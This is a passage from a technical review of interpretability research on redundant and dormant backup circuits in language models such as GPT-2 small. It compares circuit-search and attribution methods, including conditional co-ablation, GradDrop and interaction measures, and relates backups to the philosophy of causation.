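A model might have a single circuit with some spare parts, as the name movers and their backups suggest, or several separate circuits that can each do the whole task. Searches return different circuits from run to run, because any one active input is enough to turn on an OR gate. This variation alone doesn't show whether the circuits differ in a few details or in how they work.

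In a very small network, researchers can try every circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and found 85 different circuits that computed it perfectly. The 85 include every circuit that works, not only the smallest, so many of them probably overlap heavily.

The way the network computes XOR was ambiguous too. Méloux and colleagues took two sequences of logic gates that compute XOR and looked for neurons that behave like the gates. Both sequences matched the network perfectly, with 159 ways in total to match gates to neurons. The researchers suggest that this ambiguity matters more if an explanation is supposed to give a sense of understanding than if it only has to help people predict or control a model.

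### Two circuits with few edges in common

GPT-2 small has far too many circuits to list, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched it for circuits that do the same task with different edges. They wanted to test the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, their name for the assumption that each ability of a model has one mechanism, or nearly one.

They use the word "sheaf" for a circuit that still works when everything outside it is set to zero, rather than to values from another prompt. Their search method, DiscoGP, learns a mask for every edge, much as Edge Pruning does. Training rewards a circuit that gives the right answers, has few edges, and leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues added a penalty for reusing edges:

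overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model and R is the set of edges already found. The term σ(lₑ) lies between 0 and 1 and increases as the mask more strongly favours keeping edge e. The penalty therefore pushes each new search towards edges that earlier circuits did not use.

On indirect object identification, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. The circuits shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1 per cent.

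Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges, an overlap of 1.9 per cent. The real circuits shared about twice as many edges. They also seem to be the most different pair the team found. In a separate series of 20 searches with the penalty, the first two circuits overlapped by 13 per cent. Without the penalty, two searches with different random seeds found circuits that overlapped by 18.5 per cent.

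The two circuits contain fairly similar sets of heads and MLP layers, but differ much more in the connections between them. Each circuit uses about 70 per cent of the model's components, and the overlap between those components is 64 per cent.

Other tasks gave similar results. On tests of grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, and every circuit was at least 91 per cent accurate. The 20 indirect-object circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6 per cent accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

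### A circuit of three edges

Those 11 shared edges are enough for over 90 per cent accuracy when every other edge is set to zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched through the subsets of these edges and found a circuit of just three that is right 86.7 per cent of the time. It is a single chain:

input → first MLP layer → value input of head 10.7 → output

The value input supplies the information the head copies. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the score of the right name in the undamaged model. Surprisingly, a circuit built around this head still favours the right name.

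The wiring suggests an explanation, although nobody has tested it. The circuit has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so the sentence cannot influence where the head attends, and the head should attend equally to every token. It then lowers the score of each name it attends to. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" falls more, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score.

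In the undamaged model, other heads direct 10.7 towards "Mary". If the explanation above is correct, the three-edge circuit finds the answer by penalising the most frequent name, which is not how the model normally uses this head. The circuit also contains no name movers, S-inhibition heads or backups. The smallest circuit that passes an accuracy test can therefore be a poor guide to what the model normally does.

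Chen, Jin and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, with all the other edges still working.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → first MLP layer | 99.9% |
| First MLP layer → values of 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. Their discussion of the table does not explain why removing two edges does so much damage when removing one does almost none. The damaged model's 31 per cent is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two names, so it ranks the wrong name above the right one in most sentences.

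Ordinary redundancy doesn't explain this pattern. The edges form a chain, so removing any one of them breaks it. If other parts of the model compensate for that break, removing a second edge from the chain should make little difference. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is gone, removing the edge into the head's values can matter only through the few components that come after the head, yet accuracy falls from 99.8 to 31.6 per cent. Someone should repeat the measurement before drawing conclusions about redundancy from it.

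The three edges also weaken the case that the 20 circuits are separate alternatives, because they are among the 11 edges that all 20 share. Removing them from the circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, close to guessing. When Chen, Jin and colleagues barred the search from using them, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80 per cent. This suggests, but does not prove, that the three edges form a blocking set, meaning that every circuit above that accuracy uses at least one of them.

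They report that this dependence disappears when they split the task in two. In one group of sentences the right name comes first ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to"), and in the other it comes second ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to"). For each group, they found working circuits that avoid the three edges and use less than 3.5 per cent of the model's edges. But each group is an easier task. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without checking which name occurs twice. The new circuits may therefore solve a different problem from the full task.

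### The subset-sum argument

Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that low-overlap circuits should be common. They treat a circuit's effect on the output as the sum of separate contributions from its edges, and rely on possible circuits far outnumbering distinguishable sums.

1. Take all circuits with s edges out of E. There are "E choose s" of them.
2. Suppose each edge changes each output score by at most B. The total change to any score then lies between −sB and sB.
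3. Divide that range into steps of size δ. If the test measures D scores across all its prompts, the possible results fall into at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ boxes.
4. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits fall in the same box, and their scores differ by at most δ.
5. If a box contains enough circuits, they cannot all overlap heavily, so some pair in it has few edges in common.
6. If both circuits' scores are also close enough to the full model's, they give the same answers as the full model. "Close enough" means within half of the model's lead for its top answer.

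The argument assumes that contributions add up linearly and that the model's lead never falls below some minimum. It also leaves out LayerNorm's rescaling.

The proof has a larger gap between steps 5 and 6. Two circuits that share a box agree with each other, but they may both fail to match the full model in the same way. The proof assumes the circuits are close to the full model, so it does not establish that two faithful circuits with low overlap exist.

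The counting argument also works only for tests that measure few scores. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP layer, which gives 12 × 13 = 156 edges for GPT-2 small and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each additional score at least doubles the bound on the number of boxes. Beyond about 150 scores, the bound exceeds the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits share a box. The experiments count edges more finely, which allows more circuits, but the argument is still better as an intuition than as an explanation of the results.

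### Did the search find these circuits or build them?

Chen, Jin and colleagues believe that all their circuits are active when the model runs normally, so they distinguish them from dormant backups. Their experiments do not show this directly. They ran each circuit with the rest of the model set to zero, which shows what the circuit's edges can do alone but doesn't measure what those edges contribute in a normal run.

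The removal tests, however, suggest that the first two circuits are not independent ways of doing the task. If they were, the second should keep working when the first is removed. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but the model's accuracy falls to 46 per cent. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the edges around it are inactive.

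Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a circuit counts as right whenever "Mary" scores higher than "John", however small the difference. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 on every sentence would be 100 per cent accurate, even though the full model's average difference is far larger.

The choice of ablation also has a large effect on how much the circuits overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. When ACDC replaced activations with values from other prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges and shared 174, about half of each circuit. When it used zeros instead, they averaged 2,195 edges and shared 302, about 14 per cent. Much of the variation in the zero-ablated circuits may therefore reflect how the model behaves when most of it is missing.

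Training the masks may also assemble a solution that the model never uses, because the search adjusts tens of thousands of masks until the remaining edges give the right answers. The three-edge circuit looks like an example. A useful control would be to run the same search on a network with random weights. If it also found accurate circuits there, finding one in GPT-2 would be weak evidence about what GPT-2 had learned.

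Requiring a circuit to match more of the model's output makes the results more consistent. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with two training goals. When the circuit only had to favor the right answer, the lowest overlap between any two indirect-object circuits was 0.064. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 0.340. On the Python task, the same change raised the lowest overlap from 0.109 to 0.344.

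They think the second goal keeps edges that shape the model's output in general rather than edges for the task. They may be partly right, but a circuit that has to match only the choice between two names is far less constrained, and this produces some of the variety. Even with the stricter goal, the two least similar circuits shared only about a third of their combined edges, so the choice of edges is still far from unique.

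### Searching again after removing the first circuit

Another way to look for a second circuit is to delete the first and repeat the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) did this for a task that depends on whether a noun is animate. "The bridge was inspected by the" should end with a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should end with something inanimate, such as a storm. The paper's measure was the average score of several hundred nouns for people minus the average score of several hundred inanimate nouns.

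One study examined GPT-2 small and three newer models of three to four billion parameters. For each model, the researchers ranked the edges using edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients, and took the smallest circuit they tested that reached 85 per cent faithfulness. They then removed this circuit and searched the rest of the model for another. The best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.0004 in GPT-2 small and less in the other three.

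This is weaker evidence against a second circuit than it looks, because the first circuit included edges that the whole model depends on. Removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges disabled the task.

| Model | Faithfulness of the model without the top 20 edges | Best circuit found in what remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 |
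| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The two columns are nearly the same. The rest of the model cannot do the task without the 20 edges, so the second search's failure to find a circuit there that can do it adds little to what the ablation had already shown.

It also cannot rule out redundancy elsewhere in the model. The edge from the input to the first MLP layer had one of the highest scores in these circuits, and many later components use that layer's output. Removing such a widely used edge stops the model from doing the task, even if later parts of the circuit are interchangeable with others. To find those alternatives, researchers would have to keep the edge and remove only the later parts.

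Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might appear only with a different training goal, different data or a much larger set of edges. But the result is evidence against a fully separate second route from input to output, at least for this task. Random sets of 20 other high-ranking edges did far less damage than the top 20, so the model depends on some edges much more than others.

The search was also stable across three sets of example sentences, producing circuits with overlaps between 0.8 and 1. But this method scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it doesn't penalize overlap between circuits or choose randomly among equivalent edges. It would return much the same circuit even if several others worked equally well.

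### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They kept the task the same but filled the sequences with random words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed set as a control.

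Three ACDC runs for each of five sets of words in five Pythia models produced 75 circuits. The circuits differed between word sets, and those for rarer words were larger. Taken alone, this would suggest that the models copy rare and common words differently.

Further tests did not support that idea. Edges that ACDC had found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Internal values from one band could replace those from another. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization" and attribute it to greedy pruning, in which small differences between inputs determine which of several equivalent edges is kept.

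A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy a word from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests found the difference in those six.

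The tests may still miss small effects. They could reliably detect an advantage for a circuit's own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also do not measure differences between token positions or within a single component.

Bayat Makou and colleagues could see the variation between circuits only because they kept exactly the edges that ACDC chose. A common shortcut keeps every outgoing edge from any component with at least one chosen edge. The shortcut raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so it can make an incomplete set of edges look like a working circuit.

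The two papers share a co-author, Jingcheng Niu, and their results are more similar than their titles suggest. Both find many different circuits for one task, with a small group of shared edges that account for most of the performance. In GPT-2 small, the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits were over 90 per cent accurate on their own. Chen, Jin and colleagues interpret such results as competing mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret them as one mechanism with interchangeable edges. The second interpretation is better supported because it is based on tests of what the differing edges do.

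### Different examples, different circuits

A task can also have several circuits because the model handles different examples in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that an ordinary search can hide this. They mixed additions such as "10 + 50 =" with questions about which object is in which box, and searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit that covered both.

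The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes task. The circuit found using only addition scored −0.17 on the boxes task, and the one found using only the boxes task scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had merged two mechanisms, which the mixed circuit's high faithfulness did not reveal.

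The same thing may happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

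The pairs that fail in only one direction are ambiguous, because a circuit for three people may include everything needed for two. The circuits would then differ even though the mechanisms might be the same. The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, and four of them come from indirect object identification. This gives some support to splitting that task, as Chen, Jin and colleagues did, although they split it by the order of the names.

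Rai and colleagues propose scoring every edge on each example, grouping examples with similar scores, and finding a circuit for each group. The groups mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs that failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups, so the method works best where the differences are already clear.

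The size of the parts affects how consistent a circuit looks across examples. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks and five models. They identified a separate circuit for each example, made of the top 10 per cent of parts, then measured what share of each circuit's parts recur in at least half of the examples.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Individual MLP neurons |
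|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical circuit that recurs | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The following results are for EAP with integrated gradients. Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent but hardly specific to their task: removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons are specific but vary greatly between examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP layers. Components that appear in every circuit may simply be necessary for everything the model does.

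Li and Subramani also compared this method with relevance patching, another way of scoring parts, and found that changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. At the level of heads and MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model has two mechanisms, unless researchers also test whether each circuit can substitute for the other.

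## How can dormant backups be found and put back?

Penalising overlap between circuits, or searching again after deleting one, can find alternative circuits. Neither method identifies which dormant backup takes over when a particular component fails.

### A backup that single-component tests miss

Suppose component a copies an input u, and a later component b copies u only when a is missing:

output = a + b, where a = u and b = u × (1 − a)

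The input is 1 in the normal run and 0 in the spoiled run. Removing a component sets it to 0, and b responds to whatever value a then has.

| Run | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal, b removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal, a removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal, both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoiled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoiled, a restored | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spoiled, b restored | 0 | 0 | 0 |

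Noising b changes nothing because b is already 0 in the normal run, and denoising b changes nothing because it restores that same 0. Combining noising and denoising recovers both inputs of an OR gate, but here it finds only a.

Gradient-based scores also miss b. The difference between its normal and spoiled values is 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient.

Removing a first exposes b. Once a is gone, removing b as well lowers the output from 1 to 0.

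### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned this into a search method called conditional co-ablation. The researcher chooses a set S of primary components, and the method scores every other component by how much its ablation effect grows when S is also ablated.

1. Run the undamaged model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate u on its own and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
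3. Ablate all of S together and record the new logits.
4. With S still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change, δ(u | S).

The score is

score(u) = size of δ(u | S) − size of δ(u)

Each δ lists the change in every vocabulary token's logit. Its size is the variance of those changes, weighted by the probability the undamaged model assigns to each token and averaged over the prompts. A δ that raises every logit equally has size zero, as it should, because it doesn't change the model's predictions. The calculation doesn't use the right answers, so the prompts don't need labels.

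The subtraction filters out components that have a large effect whether or not S is present.

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring one component at a time in the undamaged model cannot always identify a dormant backup. Their proof compares a backup with a second component whose output is always ignored by a later part of the network. That later part uses the backup's output only when the component it backs up has been removed. In the undamaged model, the backup and the second component both output 1 and have the same gradient and ablation effect, so any score based on these quantities ranks them equally. The proof covers only backups that are completely dormant, whereas real ones usually have a small effect in a normal run.

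For two components, a short calculation shows what the method measures. Let δ(a, b) be the change from removing both. The interaction between them is

I(a, b) = δ(a, b) − δ(a) − δ(b)

which is zero if their separate effects simply add up. The effect of b once a is gone is

δ(b | a) = δ(a, b) − δ(a) = δ(b) + I(a, b)

The change in b's effect therefore equals the interaction. In the example, removing either component alone does not lower the score, but removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1.

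With three primary components, the change is the sum of seven interactions: one with each component, one with each of the three pairs, and one with all three together. Conditional co-ablation measures this sum without computing the seven terms separately.

A weakness of the formula is that it compares sizes and ignores direction, so a head that switches from hurting the answer to helping it by the same amount would score zero.

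### Results in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as S and used zero ablation to rank the other 141 heads on 96 indirect-object prompts. They repeated this with four sets of prompts. They also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
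| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution roughly tripled, rising by about 1.1, but the other heads' total rose slightly more, by about 1.2. Those other heads include the negative name movers, whose suppression weakens after the removal.

To test the ranking, Gong and colleagues checked whether the eight backup heads Wang and colleagues named came near the top. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared ablation with two gradient-based scores, ordinary attribution patching and GradDrop, a correction to it that Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AtP\**.

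| Effect measured by | Undamaged model | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Conditional co-ablation scores 0.941, while the best score from the undamaged model is 0.665. Gradient methods do almost as well when they use the same before-and-after comparison, so most of the gain comes from that comparison. The ranking is still imperfect at the top, where the first eight heads include four of the documented backups and the first 20 include six.

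This test favours any method that removes the name movers, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their effects after the same removal. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set without removing anything. Among the heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names, they identified five that contributed little and classed those as backups. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for ordinary ablation.

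The backups in GPT-2 small are partly visible in normal runs. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93 on the original eight backups, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. Both methods require some knowledge of the name movers but no ablation.

### Testing whether the match is specific

Removing any important heads might disturb the model enough to make the same late heads stand out. To test this, Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When they used these sets as S, the AUC averaged about 0.40, which is worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

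S does not have to be exact. Using only one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, and using two gave 0.97. Adding unrelated heads to all three name movers lowered the AUC more, to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

LayerNorm's rescaling does not explain the result either. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their normal values, the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, while the other heads' average growth fell below zero.

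They also tested whether the chosen heads are responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze the top eight heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing the documented backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, though the results for random heads varied a lot.

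A large loss in this test is not enough to identify a backup. Freezing GradDrop's top eight heads caused a loss of 1.36, even though none of them was a documented backup.

### Putting the heads back into the circuit

To repair an incomplete circuit, Gong and colleagues added the eight highest-scoring heads to it. They then removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, and compared how much each lost:

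incompleteness = |loss in the full model − loss in the circuit|

This resembles Wang and colleagues' completeness test for a single choice of K, except that it compares losses instead of final scores. Adding the heads lowered the incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit.

A cruder method, ranking heads by their effect after the removal without subtracting their earlier effect, did better and lowered the incompleteness to 0.18. A circuit can therefore lose the right amount of performance even if it contains the wrong heads, just as errors can cancel in a faithfulness score.

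Gong and colleagues used another test to distinguish the two. For each method, they removed the name movers and the eight heads it had chosen, then compared the logit difference with that from removing the name movers and the documented backups.

| How the eight heads were chosen | Incompleteness after adding them | Average difference from removing the documented backups |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.24 | 0.99 |
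| Effect after the removal only | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| GradDrop | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| At random | 0.50 | 1.24 |

Conditional co-ablation comes closest to the documented backups, but it is not much closer than random heads. Its gap of 0.99 is still large compared with the undamaged model's logit difference of 2.57.

### Outside the known case

GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit is the only circuit with documented backups. For other cases, Gong and colleagues removed a set of primary heads, then froze one other head at a time and used the further loss to measure how much repair that head supplied. They did this for four kinds of primary head, with three sets of prompts for each kind.

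The method's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.123, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was about 0.20 for name movers and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

Gong and colleagues also tried eight other models with up to eight billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads, then ten more heads chosen by each method, and measured how much worse the models predicted repeated text. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads in every model, averaging 6.7 times as much across model families. The average for GradDrop was 6.9 times, so conditional co-ablation's advantage on GPT-2 small did not carry over. One Qwen model, with a ratio of 22, raised both averages considerably.

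This test shows that the chosen heads matter after a removal. They may have mattered just as much before it, in which case they are not dormant backups.

The researcher must also supply S, and finding the primary components is a separate problem. Compensation can hide primary components too, as it hides component a in the toy case.

Testing candidates one at a time also runs into the OR-gate problem, this time among the backups. Suppose that two backups, b₁ and b₂, can each replace a. Once a is gone, removing b₁ changes nothing because b₂ still works, and the reverse is also true, so both score zero.

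### Corrections to gradient methods

GradDrop can find a primary component even when compensation hides its importance. In the toy case, a contributes +1 to the output directly and −1 through b, because b falls as a rises. The two cancel, so a's gradient is 0 and ordinary attribution patching gives it a score of 0.

Kramár and colleagues prevent this cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. For a model with L layers, they calculate L scores for each component and combine their absolute values:

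GradDrop score = (|score without layer 1| + … + |score without layer L|) / (L − 1)

Blocking b's layer leaves a with a score of 1, and blocking a's own layer leaves it with 0. The toy model has two layers, so a's final score is (1 + 0) / (2 − 1) = 1. But b still scores 0, because its normal and spoiled values are the same.

On a prompt that gives a city and asks for its country, GradDrop ranked three important neurons in Pythia-12B much higher than ordinary attribution patching, which had missed them. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, a sign that later components cancelled most of the direct effect. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation varies from prompt to prompt.

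GradDrop was not designed to find backups. Kramár and colleagues judge it by how well it ranks the effects of single components in the undamaged model, and a dormant backup has little effect there.

Redundancy can also arise inside one attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the value 1 and almost ignores a third with the value 0, so its output is 1. Softmax turns the head's attention scores into weights that sum to 1, so lowering the score of either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other. The output stays at 1 unless both scores fall together.

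The gradient for position j's score shows why it disappears:

gradient for j = sⱼ × Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k

Here, s is a position's attention weight and g is how strongly that weight affects the output. If the positions with substantial weight have the same g, the differences between them are zero. If the other weights are tiny, those positions add almost nothing.

Edin and colleagues make three changes to the gradient calculation:

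- They flatten the attention weights, which gives positions with different values more influence on the gradient.
- They hold LayerNorm's scaling factor fixed.
- They halve the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. If the input is 3 and the quantities are 4 and 5 times the input, their product is 180. The ordinary gradient estimates that setting the input to 0 would lower the product by 360, twice the true change.

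On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the method averaged 2.13 across tasks and models, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method tested on all of them. This score rewards circuits for outperforming the full model, so it does not test completeness. The two methods were about equal on a measure of how closely circuits match the model. In separate tests that scored input tokens, removing the flattening step usually did less harm than removing either of the other two steps.

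The flattening step assumes that all the interacting attention scores change together, which Edin and colleagues call naive. It deals with positions that are active in the normal run, so it corrects for parallel redundancy but gives no credit to b in the toy case.

### Interactions between heads

Noising and denoising can give very different results for the same head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define a head's interaction with the rest of the model as the difference:

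interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction is zero if the head contributes the same amount whether the rest of the model processes the normal prompt or the spoiled one.

On 1,000 indirect-object prompts, restoring name mover head 9.9 in a spoiled run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58. Spoiling it in a normal run (noising) lowered the difference by only 0.29, so its interaction was about −2.28. The head ranked first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising. Component a in the toy case has the same pattern, with a denoising effect of 1, a noising effect of 0 and an interaction of −1.

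Component b has an effect of 0 in both tests, so its interaction with the rest of the model is also 0. Finding b requires measuring its interaction with a specifically. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the name movers and their backups, using the formula for I(a, b) with the logit difference as the output. The table shows how much the logit difference fell when they ablated each backup. The second column adds the measured interaction to the first.

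| Backup head | With the name movers working | With the name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Only heads 10.2 and 11.2 change a lot. Of the four heads that most resemble name movers, only 10.6 responds noticeably. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 help about as much before the knockout as after it, so they look more like minor name movers than backups. This may partly explain why conditional co-ablation ranks only half of the eight heads at the top, although the two studies used different ablations.

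After the knockout, head 11.2 switches from hurting the answer to helping it. Its effect is smaller in absolute size than before, so a score based on size could miss it.

The heads left out of a circuit can also switch, as a group, from being useful to being harmful when the circuit is ablated. Ablating the 118 heads outside the 26-head circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had been ablated.

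Ablating pairs of layers also revealed compensation in the task with years. Ablating one early MLP layer in GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.37, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.52. Ablating both lowered it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum. Earlier researchers had described the early MLP layers mainly as a chain, in which ablating one layer should make the next matter less.

### What each method costs

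The table gives the cost of scoring GPT-2 small's heads on one set of prompts. A forward pass is one run of the model.

| Method | Cost | Finds b in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | No |
| Edin and colleagues' method | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | No |
| GradDrop | 12 more backward passes than attribution patching | No |
| Conditional co-ablation | 283 forward passes | Yes, if S contains a |
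| Each candidate paired with each name mover | 567 forward passes | Yes, if a is among the heads paired |
| All pairs of heads | 10,296 forward passes, plus 144 for single heads | Yes |

Reusing intermediate results cuts GradDrop's extra computation roughly in half. Conditional co-ablation uses 283 passes, two for each of the 141 candidates and one for the model without S. These took about six seconds with 48 prompts on one GPU. The same method took six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

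At the speeds Gong and colleagues report, testing all pairs of heads would take only about three and a half minutes in GPT-2 small and about a day in Llama-3.1-8B. The researcher would not need to identify the primary heads first, because strong interactions would point to both the primary heads and their backups. When Gong and colleagues mapped the interactions among the known circuit heads, the name movers and backups stood out as a group. Adding up each candidate's interactions with the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.927, nearly as high as the full method's.

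GPT-2 small's edges form about 528 million pairs, and testing them at the same speed would take about four months.

Testing pairs also fails when a component has two backups that can each replace it. Removing any two of the three components leaves one that still works, so only removing all three reveals the redundancy. Each additional backup adds another component that must be removed at the same time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that a method guaranteed to find backups must search all combinations of components, which is infeasible for large models. They suggest first grouping heads that seem to do the same job.

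## Should an explanation include parts that are idle in normal use?

Once researchers have identified a backup head, they have to decide whether to include it in the explanation. One reason to leave it out is that a circuit explains what the undamaged model does on certain inputs, and a part that did nothing on those inputs did not cause the output. A reason to include it is that an explanation should also predict what happens when someone removes a part or changes the input. A compromise is to report several circuits, or to report one circuit and say which part takes over when another fails.

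The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause, and philosophers have long argued about cases with the same structure.

### Overdetermination and preemption

In overdetermination, two causes act at once and either alone would have been enough. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives the example of an arsonist who drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes. In preemption, one cause acts and stops another from acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. The other would have fired but holds back after seeing the first pull the trigger.

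Parallel redundancy is a case of overdetermination, while a dormant backup is a case of preemption, because it acts only when the main mechanism fails. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) classifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small as preemption. This fits head 10.2, which contributes more once the name movers are removed, but not heads 9.0 and 9.7. Those two run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and before name mover 10.0, so they cannot respond to any of the three. They produce the same output whether or not the name movers work, so the name movers do not preempt them.

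The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would still have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and ablating a single component is a version of it. The test misses causes that are redundant or have a backup. If lightning and another fire were each enough to burn down a forest, the forest would still have burned without the lightning. Similarly, a dictator shot by one assassin would still have died without him if a second was ready to shoot.

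Halpern's definition repairs the test by holding some other facts fixed. A candidate is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The candidate and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if they stay frozen at their actual values and the candidate changes, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets these conditions alone.

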